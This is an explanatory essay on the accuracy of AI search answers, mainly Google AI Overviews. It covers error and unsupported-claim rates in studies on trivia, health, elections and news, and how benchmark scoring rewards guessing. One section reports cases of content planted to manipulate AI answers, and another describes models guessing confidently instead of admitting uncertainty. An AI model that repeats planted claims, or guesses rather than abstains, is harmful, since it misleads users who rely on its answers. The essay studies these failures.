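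On other subjects the web has plenty of pages, many of them unreliable. In September 2026, Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam reported through Australia's ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, that AI Overviews reinforced some conspiracy theories. One Overview cited a source that linked to a prominent conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon. Google replied that Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". If so, the user's wording could be part of the cause, since phrases used mostly by believers will tend to match pages that believers wrote.

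### Planted material

People can also fill a data void on purpose. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that called him a world-champion hot-dog eater. By the next day, AI tools including ChatGPT and Gemini had picked up the claim, as eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* recounts. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, though the company says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced.

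ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company related to a Texas oil refinery startup under investigation by the reporters. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world. The phone numbers did not work, and the reporters could find no trace of the executives they looked up. The site's code still contained a message that an unfinished feature could be requested "in your next prompt", apparently left over from an AI website builder. The company is registered in Texas, but everything on the site appears to be fictional.

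Google's AI Overview presented the company as real. When a reporter searched for an award mentioned on the site, the Overview named the company among "recent notable recipients". The leftover message suggests that the site may have been an unfinished draft rather than a deliberate deception. Because so little else had been written about the company, its own website could be the source of both the claim and its apparent confirmation. Google told ProPublica that Overviews surface reliable information for the "vast majority" of queries.

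In August 2026, US prosecutors charged two men with defrauding more than two dozen women of over $1.3 million. According to the FBI, one of the men posed as a professional athlete on social media, and some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. A court document alleges that, because of his posts, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a professional athlete.

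These are allegations, and they implicate Google less than some of the coverage suggested. The passage from the court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) doesn't name AI Overviews. The connection to Google comes from a Los Angeles Times report that the man had shared screenshots of an Overview repeating the false identity. According to Fortune (2026), the government dates the scheme to February 2022, more than two years before AI Overviews launched, so the alleged fraud didn't depend on them at the start. The case is still troubling because some of the women checked, as the disclaimers recommend, and what they found allegedly repeated the lie.

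### Missing context

Even an accurate AI search answer can mislead if it omits context. In January 2026, the Guardian reported on AI Overviews for health searches, which it had shown to charities, medical experts and patient groups. For "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the Overview gave a set of numbers. Experts objected that the normal range depends on age, sex, ethnicity, medication and other health conditions, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with the numbers, conclude that nothing was wrong and put off seeing a doctor. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports that some of the ranges also differed substantially from accepted medical guidance.

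Experts said other answers in the investigation were wrong. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another answer listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which it is not.

According to Search Engine Journal, Google objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". That objection is reasonable when the complaint is about missing context, because the rest of an Overview might supply it, but Google was better placed than anyone to produce the full answers. Google also said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. That reply largely fails to address the complaint about the liver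 tests, because a range can be right for a typical adult and still mislead the person reading it.

Google then removed the Overviews for two of the liver queries, as Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed. But the Guardian's reporters still got Overviews at first when they searched for "LFT reference range" and "LFT test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) also reports that the removal covered only specific phrases. This looks like the query-by-query repair that Google had played down in 2024. Google declined to comment on individual removals but said it works on broad improvements when Overviews miss context.

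Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but warned that the underlying problem remained. Google left up Overviews on cancer and mental health that experts had also criticized, and told the Guardian that these linked to well-known, reputable sources. Such links don't establish that the advice was right. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs in which 44.1% of medical queries triggered an Overview, more than double the overall rate.

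### The limits of anecdotal evidence

In its replies about the health answers, the bakery, the fictional company and the conspiracy theories, Google made claims about the "vast majority" of answers. Those claims could be true even if Google produced every one of the answers in question. One confirmed error is almost no evidence against a claim about the vast majority, though it is enough to refute a claim that a product never makes that kind of error.

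A few dozen famous cases can't show how often AI Overviews are wrong, partly because Google shows so many of them. Suppose it shows roughly 1.9 billion a day. An error rate of one in a million would produce 1,900 wrong answers a day, and a rate of one in ten would produce 190 million. Either would be more than newspapers could report.

The famous cases aren't a random sample of errors. People share answers that are funny or frightening, and some write queries to provoke them. Google complained in 2024 of nonsensical searches that seemed "aimed at producing erroneous results". This makes AI search look worse than it is in ordinary use, but dull errors attract little attention, which makes it look better. South West Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo* reports that Brereton told CNBC he hadn't initially been looking for mistakes in Microsoft's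 demonstration. If he hadn't looked closely, the wrong margins for Gap might have gone unnoticed for much longer. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem if they all come from the news. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases, each with one media article, to study how organizations and others respond. They sorted the responses into categories that include product restrictions, legal action, and avoidance and denial. Such material is better suited to this than to estimating error rates, but Popchanovska and colleagues caution that a reported response may be only an announcement. Their data don't show whether anyone carried it out or whether it worked.

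The same caution applies to Google's dozen improvements and to Microsoft's promise to learn from feedback. Outsiders can sometimes test a fix by repeating the search with different words, as the Guardian did with the liver tests. This test is not conclusive, because the newspaper found that the same query could produce different summaries at different times. To measure how often the answers are wrong, testers need to choose the questions before seeing any answers and count the correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

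## How often AI answers are wrong or unsupported

Outside researchers and journalists have run several tests of how often AI answers are wrong or unsupported. Their headline figures range from about 5% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the tests counted.

### Three rates

The error rate is the share of questions that a product answers wrongly, and testers need to know the right answers to calculate it. The unsupported rate is the share of statements that the cited pages don't back up. Testers can calculate it from the answer and the pages alone, so it measures grounding rather than truth. The violation rate is the share of queries for which the answer breaks the company's own content rules. Google's figure of one in 7 million is a violation rate.

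One product can have very different error, unsupported-statement and violation rates. Suppose it gives 100 answers of ten statements each. Nine of the answers are wrong, 110 of the 1,000 statements go beyond the cited pages, and none of the text is harmful or obscene. The error rate is 9%, the unsupported rate is 11% and the violation rate is zero. If every answer contains at least one of the 110 unsupported statements, a critic could accurately say that 100% of the answers contain something unsupported.

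### Short factual questions

The best-known error rate comes from Oumi, an AI startup that tested AI Overviews for a New York Times report, which The Star republished. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions for language models. It ran the questions through Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex ones, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October and 91% in February, which left about 650 and 390 wrong answers. With so many questions, chance could shift each figure by only about one percentage point, so it doesn't explain the improvement on this test.

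Correct answers became harder to check over the same months. Oumi called a correct answer ungrounded if the linked websites didn't completely support it, and the share of correct answers with this problem rose from 37% to 56%. Although Gemini 3 answered more questions correctly, the share of questions with both a correct answer and links that fully supported it fell from 54% in October (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% in February (0.91 × 0.44).

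The wrong answers had various causes. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three links didn't mention the date, another was vague, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. On another question, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a simpler misreading, in which Google found the right tourism website for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but misidentified the river west of the city.

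Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information. A mistake in the answer key usually means a correct answer is marked wrong, so the true accuracy may be a little above 91%. Google also objected that people don't search for such things. That objection is more serious, but it isn't clear whether real searches would produce more errors or fewer. The Decoder points out that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary screening, so they are harder than average. But OpenAI designed them for models without web access, and many hard trivia questions become easy once the system can look up the answer. In Google's analysis, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time. If that test was comparable to Oumi's, search removed about two thirds of the errors.

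SimpleQA dates from 2024, so it has no questions about recent events. It can't measure mistakes like one a data analyst in Toronto found when he asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read in the Overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

### "Tens of millions" of errors an hour

The newspaper's report also contains an estimate, which it credits to Oumi, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. An estimate like this multiplies three quantities:

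wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share of searches that show an Overview × share of Overviews that are wrong

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an Overview and 9% of Overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million wrong Overviews an hour. The "tens of millions" figure depends on that assumption that every search shows one. Xu and colleagues got an Overview for 13.7% of their queries. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million Overviews an hour, of which 7 million would be wrong.

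The estimate changed as others repeated it. Search Engine Land reported both that searchers could be getting "millions" of inaccurate answers a day and that tens of millions an hour might be wrong. The second figure is far larger, since 51 million an hour is about 1.2 billion a day. The Decoder wrote "millions" an hour, which fits the lower calculation.

The 51 million and 7 million figures don't measure ordinary use. The 9% error rate comes from difficult trivia, and the 13.7% comes from trending US queries, about half of them about sports. Multiplying these rates assumes that Overviews are wrong as often on searches for a tournament schedule as on SimpleQA questions. If the error rate on everyday searches were 1%, the total would be under 800,000 an hour. If it were 9% and Overviews appeared on half of all searches, the total would be about 26 million an hour. A better estimate would require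 grading a random sample of Overviews from real searches.

### Statements and the pages they cite

To measure the unsupported rate, Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into single factual claims. The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the Overview cited and chose one of five verdicts. This produced 98,020 verdicts on 7,491 Overviews.

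| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported only in broad terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
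| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

Xu and colleagues count the last three rows as unsupported, for a total of 11.0%. Of that, 4.1 percentage points are claims that conflict with at least one cited page. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The Artemis claim was wrong, because the mission was a flyby, but the claim about Coachella tickets may well be true. When a page contradicts an Overview, the page could be wrong.

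The average Overview contained about 13 claims, and 41.9% of Overviews were fully supported. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, only 22% of Overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported (0.89^13). Differences in length explain some of the gap, but unsupported claims probably also cluster in a minority of Overviews. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support, and in 64 no claim did.

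Two people checked 100 of the automated grader's verdicts and disagreed with only two, both of which were too generous. A bigger weakness is that the researchers didn't collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and other social platforms, so a claim that came from a YouTube video would look unsupported. Even if every claim that might have come from these platforms was supported there, the rate of unsupported claims would still be about 5.3%. Weather queries also inflated the rate. Forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages, so the grader marked some temperatures as unsupported even though they were probably right when Google displayed them.

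In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google replied that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and may add related material from extra searches. Drawing on several pages can't explain the result, because the grader compared each claim with all the cited pages together. The extra searches could explain it if Google used pages it didn't cite, but readers still couldn't check those claims by following the links.

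### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for health. From September 16 to 18, 2026, the researchers submitted to Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers divided the Overviews into 24,060 statements but could check only about half against a cited page. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements whose cited pages the software could not fully read.

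To check the statements, they used HallOumi, the same classifier that Oumi had used for the New York Times. It found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. The researchers then judged 100 statements themselves and found HallOumi too strict. It recognized 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported, and it caught 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported. If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should report

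0.761 × p + (1 − 0.909) × (1 − p).

Setting this equal to 47.1% gives the researchers' corrected estimate, p = 56.7%. Its margin of error is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the estimate depends on only 100 human judgments.

The same correction gives a rough idea of how much HallOumi's strictness affected Oumi's test. If HallOumi's error rates were similar there, about 20% of correct answers in October and 48% in February would have lacked full support, instead of 37% and 56%. The error rates may differ between trivia and medical questions, but strictness alone wouldn't explain why grounding got worse.

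Agnoli and colleagues estimate, after correction, that about 43% of cited statements in health Overviews lacked support. Xu and colleagues put the figure for health at only about 5%, though their sample had just 74 Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and different grading model explain much of the gap. The studies also counted support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages cited for that statement. The stricter rule is closer to what readers need, since few will search eight pages for the source of one sentence.

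Agnoli and colleagues also graded the advice itself. For each HealthBench question, physicians had listed what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid, and had given each item points. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Most of the lost points were for omissions, so the score doesn't mean that 62% of the advice was wrong. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and even within accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the loss. The physicians had written their lists for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than Overviews.

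The same grading also checked for specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims that physicians had said an answer should avoid. Overviews made at least one such claim on 22.2% of the 2,065 questions for which physicians had named one. One claim to avoid was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Overviews did much better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency on 94.9% of 413 questions.

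OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did this grading, and in a separate check it agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. The questions had a median length of 31 words, which is long for a search engine, but the scores were almost the same for shorter, single questions.

Overviews whose statements had good support were no more accurate or complete than the rest, and those that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations. This complicates using the unsupported rate as a stand-in for the error rate. Agnoli and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the model relies mainly on what it learned in training, or that the system writes an answer and then looks for pages that fit it. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

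In April 2025, Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care, based on real Bing searches, and compared Google's AI Overviews with its featured snippets. Both appeared on 322 results pages, and they were inconsistent on about a third of those pages. Most often the numbers differed, for example in how long baby acne lasts. Only 1.8% of the pairs contradicted each other directly, as when one answer said a food was safe in pregnancy and the other said it wasn't. In those cases one answer must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't identify which. The study didn't measure how often Overviews were wrong or unsupported. It also can't test Google's claim that they are as accurate as snippets, because two sources can disagree often and still be equally accurate.

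Hu and colleagues also found advice to consult a professional in only 11% of Overviews and 7% of snippets. They acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need such advice, and a query about when babies start to smile probably doesn't. In the code of the results pages, they found 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Of these, 16% were irrelevant to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, which suggests that Google's checks remove some bad answers.

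### News and elections

Tests of news answers have produced some of the most alarming figures, partly because they count several kinds of failure together. In 2025, journalists in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. According to the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, which could include poor sourcing, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

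Forum AI, a company that has experts judge AI answers, ran a similar test in 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum AI reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, gives the total as more than 12,500 answers. The 36% is the figure to compare with other error rates, because the 90% also depends on what the judges considered biased or a poor source, and people disagree about that much more than about facts such as dates.

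Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode answered election questions that used wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all election questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

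Results varied widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample contained the same number of answers from each product, the overall average implies a rate of about 7% for the other four. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test went through its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. Anthropic had run its own election test with more than 600 prompts, but that test measured whether Claude searched the web when it should, not whether its answers were right.

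*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation, classed 29% of answers to its general English questions as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, about twice Gardner's 13.9%. More than half of those answers were only incomplete or unclear. Of all the answers, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate, so about 12% had factual problems, which is close to Gardner's figure. The two studies still differ on which answers could mislead a voter. ISD includes all 12%, while Gardner includes only answers that could make someone miss a step, a deadline or the right day. An answer from Meta's Muse Spark that gave Election Day as November 4, a day late, would count under either definition.

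Refusals also affect these rates, because a product can't give a wrong date if it doesn't answer. A low error rate is therefore less impressive if the product often declines to answer. In the nonprofit's test, the products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. But for a voter with a simple question, a refusal may be better than a wrong date, provided it sends them to an election office.

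### Why the studies disagree about sources

Researchers disagree about whether Overviews cite better pages than ordinary search returns. Xu and colleagues concluded that Overviews' sources were more credible than the rest of the first page. Agnoli and colleagues found them somewhat worse, as did an earlier study by Aral and colleagues that sorted sources into broad credibility classes.

The main reason is probably the choice of ordinary results. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score for websites that runs from 0 to 1, on which Reuters gets 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. They compared the Overview's sources with different portions of the first page for the same query:

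| Ordinary results included | Average score of Overview's sources | Average score of ordinary results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The Overview column changes slightly because some queries lacked a score for the comparison.)

Overviews score much better than the whole page of search results, about half of which consisted of links to social media and other sites with user posts, but slightly worse than the first few results. Agnoli and colleagues used only the first five, so the two studies' findings are closer than they appear from their summaries. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their more detailed measure, which assesses individual pages on criteria such as whether they name a qualified author and disclose their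 funding. That may have contributed, but Xu and colleagues' own figures for the first five results also slightly favor ordinary search. The differences for the first five results were small in both studies.

The fairest comparison depends on how far down the page people read. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which users looked at only the first three to five results. Overviews offer little or no improvement in sources to those users, but a large improvement to someone who would have scrolled down to a Facebook post.

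The subject of the question also matters. For health questions, ordinary results contained a larger share of pages from the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service, while Overviews drew more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. Hu and colleagues rated the most frequently cited sites and placed 17% of the Overviews' citations in the lowest group, which included shops and social media, compared with 35% of ordinary links. This comparison also covered the wider page rather than just the top results.

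### What would have happened without the AI answer

A 9% error rate is good if people who use ordinary search results are wrong 20% of the time, but bad if they are wrong 2% of the time. Oumi's test can't settle this because, as The Decoder notes, it didn't examine whether users would have found better answers in the traditional results. The Overview about the Bob Marley museum was wrong, but someone who opened the Wikipedia page instead would have found both 1986 and 1987 and might also have chosen the wrong year.

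In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, compared six chatbots, the AI summaries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and the ordinary results of four search engines. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. For example, one asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

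On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google disagreed with the method, saying that many of the failed responses contained useful context and links. It also said the queries were rare.

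NPR's scoring was generous to ordinary search. A page of results failed only if all the relevant links uncritically repeated the false story, so one good link was enough for a pass, even if many people would never have opened it. This strengthens the finding that chatbots did better than ordinary search and weakens the finding that the summaries did worse. The test was also small and covered only deliberate falsehoods that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, so it can't show whether a chatbot is better than a search engine for other questions, such as those about taxes or train times.

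Kasianenko and colleagues studied both AI Overviews and ordinary results for searches about conspiracy theories in January 2026. On "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents, 12.5% of Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. But the ordinary results for conspiratorial searches could be worse, since they included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the same beliefs.

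None of these researchers put the same questions to people using ordinary search or to experts answering from memory. The closest thing in NPR's report is a remark by Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington, who said that a teacher whose students got three quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic". Caulfield has a lot of experience with how people search, but he didn't measure this. A human error rate would be most useful for health questions, where an Overview that gets 38.2% of a physician's points might still be better than what a worried parent would find alone.

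### Figures older than the current model

All of these researchers collected their answers before Google moved Search to Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026. The most recent are Agnoli and colleagues' results from September and the nonprofit's sample from October. Hu and colleagues' data were 19 months old by November, and Oumi's better score is for Gemini 3. Some of the other products have also changed since they were tested.

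Newer models will probably give fewer wrong answers. Overviews improved by six percentage points on SimpleQA in four months, and The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on one independent index was 38 points lower than Gemini 3's. But the other rates may not improve at the same time; grounding was worse in Oumi's February test. Results can also get worse on a particular kind of question. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that in NewsGuard's regular test of ten chatbots, the share of responses to news prompts containing false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025.

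Rerunning the old questions would only partly test the current products, because companies sometimes fix the examples that testers show them. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. A fair test would need equally difficult questions that the companies haven't seen.

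## Why a capable model can still be an unreliable product

Some of the companies whose products gave these wrong answers also make models that prove mathematical theorems. These proofs show a model's best performance, but users depend on its reliability, meaning how consistently it is right across repeated tries and varied wordings. An executive who has seen a model solve a very hard problem can sincerely call it accurate. The claim may still mislead customers, who ask other questions, often of a smaller model, and usually see only one answer to each.

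### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference between models' best performance and their reliability. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models, without web search or other tools.

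They used these runs to estimate how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if someone asked each question in a group four times. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter test.

If a model's errors fell at random, its chance of 16 right answers in a row would be p¹⁶, where p is its accuracy on a single try. For the top five, p averages 96.9%, so that chance would be about 60%. The measured figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs. The other half came from questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others. A company that tries such a question only once may see a right answer and miss the problem.

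Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the model Google now uses in Search, answered 92.5% of questions correctly on a single try and 68.9% correctly on all 16 tries. Most of its failures involved images. Kelly and colleagues report that its results were 45.5 percentage points lower with images than without, which implies about 95% for text alone and 50% for questions with a picture. Most searches are text, so the 68.9% probably understates how reliable Hydrogen would be on similar questions in Search.

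These figures aren't error rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Human testers working without calculators got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did. The researchers didn't test people on repeated tries or on the variants, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent.

### Benchmark scores and real work

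Benchmarks also tend to leave out work that is hard to grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and people graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

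The 17-point difference comes from a small test. An earlier round used 11 tasks, all from one organization (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A law firm or a hospital might get a different result, but the test is good evidence that two models with the same index score can differ a lot in practice.

The ranking also depends on what the testers measure. Astra came first of the 18 models on Kelly and colleagues' consistency test, with 92.4%, and Fable 5.2 came ninth, with 73.7%. OpenAI and Anthropic could each honestly claim to have the more dependable model, OpenAI by citing that test and Anthropic by citing Epoch's.

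*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores diverge from performance on real work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, so a high score doesn't mean that a model matches a person. They also favor tasks whose answers are easy to check. And companies sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

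### The model in the product

The highest scores can also require more time and money than a search engine can spend on a question. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Fable 5.2 led the company's index, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and took more than four minutes to begin its output. A search question would cost much less because it takes far less work than a benchmark task. But no company could run a free search engine with a model that did as much work on each question as on a benchmark task, since 1.9 billion AI Overviews a day at $26.54 each would cost about $50 billion a day.

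A vendor can use a smaller model or reduce the reasoning effort, which is how much text a model produces to work through a problem before it answers. Kelly and colleagues tested high and low effort. At low effort, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 95.6% to 90.9% on a single try, and from 80.5% to 63.1% when it had to be right on all 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on all 16 tries fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that measured only single-try accuracy could reasonably decide that the cheaper setting was almost as good.

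Hydrogen, however, did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting, so Google may lose little reliability on questions like these if it runs Hydrogen at low effort in Search to save money.

Vendors disclose some of these differences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work", so customers can at least tell that the two models have different purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier version, promises "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in demanding professional work, which is close to puffery. But it also reports that the model scored 72.6% on a benchmark of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. Customers who read these figures can see that the model is slow by chat standards and often fails.

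Google's disclosures are harder to apply to a particular answer, because the company doesn't appear to have said which AI Overviews Hydrogen writes and which other models write. Even if the strongest Gemini model does "lead the industry in accuracy", as Google's spokesperson put it, a smaller one may have written the Overview a reader sees.

### Rewards for guessing

Many benchmarks also give a higher score to a model that guesses than to one that admits it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

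Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better. It would still be better if the chance were 1%. But if a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

points on average, and the model should abstain. More generally, if p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty for a wrong answer, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average. That is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which for a 3-point penalty is 75%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

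Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might grade that response lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, show how much the scoring rule matters. They ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi later used on AI Overviews:

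| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1-point penalty | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Points per 100 questions, 3-point penalty | −209.8 | −46.4 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

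The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations. They had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four of the leading models they tested, but also lost some right ones. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the change. But with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28.

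When the researchers' instructions included the scoring rule, the models abstained more often as the penalty for errors increased. But under a rule equivalent to a 3-point penalty, all four still averaged below zero without the double check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Scoring explains why models keep guessing, but they start earlier, while learning from their training text. A model can learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that after this first stage a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing's statistical method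 of using the things that appear once in a sample to estimate how many others the sample missed. Later training can teach the model to abstain on these questions, unless its developers reward it for guessing.

Retrieval gives a model fewer reasons to guess, but it doesn't change the scoring when a search finds nothing useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. A search engine can easily do this by leaving out the AI answer and showing only links.

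This research shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much this incentive has influenced any particular company. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scores lower on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so accuracy on that benchmark can't have been its only concern. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, which would be surprising if developers cared only about scores that reward guessing.

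### Choosing which scores to report

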